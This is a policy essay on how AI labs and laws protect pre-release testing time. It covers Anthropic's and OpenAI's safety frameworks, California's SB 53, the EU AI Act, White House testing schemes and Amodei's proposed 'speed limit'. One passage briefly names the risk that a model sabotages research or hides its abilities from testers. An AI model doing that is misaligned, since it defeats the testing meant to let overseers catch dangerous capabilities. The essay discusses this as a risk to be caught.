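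Anthropic has delayed models even though no rule required it to. In November 2026 it postponed the main stage of training (pretraining) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, which delayed some launches. More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work.

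Anthropic was willing to slow down a little on its own, despite what it had told investors about competition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares had dipped below the offer price the week before the announcement. They were up about 8 per cent that morning, so investors did not obviously object. But Anthropic had just completed its record share sale, and a lab that was running out of money might not have made the same choice.

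### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests for several kinds of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. The framework doesn't specify how many days the tests should take.

It also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

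The clause exists because a safeguard achieves less when a criminal can use someone else's model. That is true, but the clause could also spread one company's financial trouble to others. Suppose a lab with three months of cash left releases a model that helps people break into computer networks, with weak filters. OpenAI could then relax its own filters even if it had plenty of money, and Anthropic could argue that its model made little difference to a danger that already existed. Both could end up only slightly safer than the most desperate lab in the industry, which is a weak standard.

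OpenAI's leaders can't waive all of their safety obligations. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. A safety committee of its non-profit parent can stop a release. On paper, the directors' duty is stricter than Anthropic's, but it protects testing time only if the committee learns in time that testing was rushed.

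### What Anthropic's shareholders can't do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put safety ahead of profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and at a listed company they need about $2 million of shares. A customer or a member of the public who thought a model had too little testing couldn't sue under this law.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. According to the S-1 that the company filed in October, the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and generally choose and can remove a majority of its directors. The founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes and can choose the other directors, so investors who wanted faster releases couldn't take over the board.

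Investors could still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its staff's pay. But the founders also own shares and may want to stay ahead of OpenAI, in which case they could use their votes to protect the decision to hurry. Only the trust could then intervene, by appointing new directors who could replace the chief executive. That might work against years of recklessness, but it is far too slow and drastic a remedy for a test that lasted eight days instead of 20.

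### Legal duties before a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a lab that gave outside evaluators two days to test a model, or no time at all, would comply if its framework allowed this and it reported it honestly.

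SB 53 could in principle make a company's promises enforceable. If a lab's framework guaranteed testers four weeks, breaking that guarantee would be illegal. But the lab could revise the framework as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also covers its SB 53 duties in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which limits how far the law can hold the company to that policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

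New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have given a lab a reason to keep testing until it could defend releasing a model in court, though it would not have set a testing period either.

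The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum for testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion, more than it would gain by launching a week or two early.

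The code of practice's 20 business days for testing are only guidance, and developers can decline to sign the code and demonstrate compliance another way, as Meta chose to do. A lab could also arguably meet the guideline through its own staff's tests while giving outside testers less time. One outside tester, SecureBio, had GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 calendar days, less than 20 business days, well after the Commission gained its power to impose fines.

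### The White House's unpublished framework

President Trump's voluntary scheme for government access to new models is based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

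The order sets 30 days of access as a maximum, so a lab that offered three days would still be taking part. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials pushed for 14. Longer access would have delayed their products, but joining is voluntary, so the difference matters only if labs would lose much by refusing.

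The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models might be binding in practice. The administration finalised it in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. A company that wants government contracts, or fears losing them, may treat a voluntary request as an order. That pressure could protect testing time better than a published rule with small fines, but officials could also stop applying it without telling anyone.

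The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own agreements, also voluntary, to test models before deployment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May these covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September, Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement and sets no testing period.

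| Safeguard | What it requires | Who can waive or change it | Minimum testing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | A pause if protections weren't ready | Anthropic's board, which removed it in 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Regular risk reports, and delay in some situations | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Tests, and safeguards for high-risk models | OpenAI, including when a rival is careless | None |
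| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a report with each release | The lab can revise its own framework | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluation and reduction of serious risks | Labs can decline to sign the code | 20 business days, as guidance |
| White House framework | Nothing compulsory | Any lab, by not taking part | None, and a maximum of 30 days |
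| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Any signatory | None |

### Amodei's proposed speed limit

In the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. Labs would assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as before a public release. Government agencies, or companies they license, would test frontier models. Evaluators would work inside the labs. Labs would have to wait before using a model to help build its successors, and the government could hold back models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

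The testing principle would do the most to protect testing time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and compares these combined powers to a licence to train. An agency that can refuse permission can also insist on finishing its tests first, even if the lab is short of money. This protection could be weaker if the law gave the agency its own deadline, because the studies of the Food and Drug Administration suggest that reviewers with a fixed date may also rush.

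The proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which attracted more attention, would restrict only the use of a new model in research aimed at making later models more capable. It would not set a minimum testing period, so a lab could sell the model to the public on the first day. The wait might even make an early launch slightly more attractive, because sales would be one of the few valuable uses of the model during that time.

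Delaying a lab's use of its best model to develop the next one could still help with safety. The lab will take longer between generations, so testers will have more time, before the model can influence a successor, to find out whether it sabotages research or hides its abilities. The delay also makes a lead less valuable. If being a month ahead no longer lets a lab pull further ahead through faster research, the lab loses less by spending that month on tests.

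Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times presented the gap as a sign of investor pressure to release models, but it gave no example of an investor asking for a shorter wait. Competition between labs explains the gap at least as well, since a wait puts a lab at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals must wait too. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and may extend it.

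In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that once AI can improve itself, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Even the longer delay would help only if people used the time well, and Häggström wants development to stop altogether.

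Amodei defends acting alone by arguing that good practices spread. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he writes that those companies soon become more interested in it. This could work for inexpensive practices that recruits notice. A rival short of cash seems less likely to copy a release delay that holds up its main source of new revenue.

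### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's critics suspect that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had applied that term to the November plan. In October he had objected to an Anthropic-drafted bill that would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought this would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

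He had a point about the number. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took roughly twice that much computing, and the cost of a given amount falls every year. Months of paperwork would be much harder for a start-up with 40 employees than for Anthropic. But legislators can exempt small companies without abandoning the rules. Most of California's duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

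In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning and about to list its shares. The November plan partly addresses this objection, since it would give a public agency the power to stop a model. OpenAI's proposal of the same day doesn't, because it has no role for government and no means of enforcement.

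Secret rules more clearly favor incumbents, because a small lab can't plan its testing around a rule it hasn't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the White House framework were the big ones, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm, which a firm seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to request. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and some are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

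### A minimum testing period for every lab

A minimum testing time that applied to every lab would remove one of the main rewards for rushing. Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and each week that only one model is on sale, its maker takes $500 million in sales from the other lab. A lab that launches after one week instead of four gains $1.5 billion if its rival waits, and avoids losing $1.5 billion if its rival also rushes. Each lab therefore has a financial reason to rush whatever the other does, although neither gains anything when both do. If both had to test for at least four weeks, neither could gain sales by launching before then.

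The rule would also change what a lab does when investors set a deadline. In the worked example of a lab choosing its testing time, the lab released its model after three weeks of testing, with a 9.4 per cent risk of an accident, because a $10 billion funding round closed then. A four-week minimum would make the lab miss the round, so it would have no reason to hurry. It would test for 9.2 weeks, cutting the risk to 2.0 per cent.

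The lab would lose the $10 billion and another $3.1 billion from the delay but avoid $7.4 billion in expected accident losses, leaving it about $5.7 billion worse off. If an accident cost everyone together ten times what it cost the lab, the expected harm would fall by about $74 billion. The lab's loss would shrink or vanish if investors knew about the rule when they chose the deadline, because they could set it a few weeks later. A minimum testing time is therefore much cheaper if governments announce it well in advance.

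Delaying a release ordinarily costs a large lab little. If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue by 10 per cent, a four-week wait would postpone about $385 million in sales, equal to 0.3 per cent of the $130 billion on its balance sheet. Some of that time would go on testing anyway. A company in Stability AI's position in early 2024, behind on its bills and looking for a rescuer, might not survive a four-week delay.

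Exempting struggling labs would be a mistake, since they may have the least reason to be careful. Regulators could instead let a lab start the waiting period with a late training version of its model, or sell the model to a few vetted customers during that period. Lenders might also lend against a finished model if they knew when it could go on sale.

It is hard to decide when a required testing period should start. If every change to the model restarted it, labs would have a reason not to fix problems. OpenAI, for example, would have had to wait several more weeks after correcting the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But if no change restarted the period, a lab could submit an early version and release a very different one. A workable rule would probably restart the period only after a large gain in capability, and someone outside the lab would have to judge that. The rule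 would also have to guarantee testers enough computing and access, because four weeks under a tight usage limit could be less useful than one week with ample access.

A minimum testing time also has to cover the rivals that labs fear. An American law wouldn't stop a Chinese company from releasing its model for anyone to download. A European law would apply to any developer selling in Europe, but a lab could launch in the United States first and do its testing afterward, before launching in Europe.
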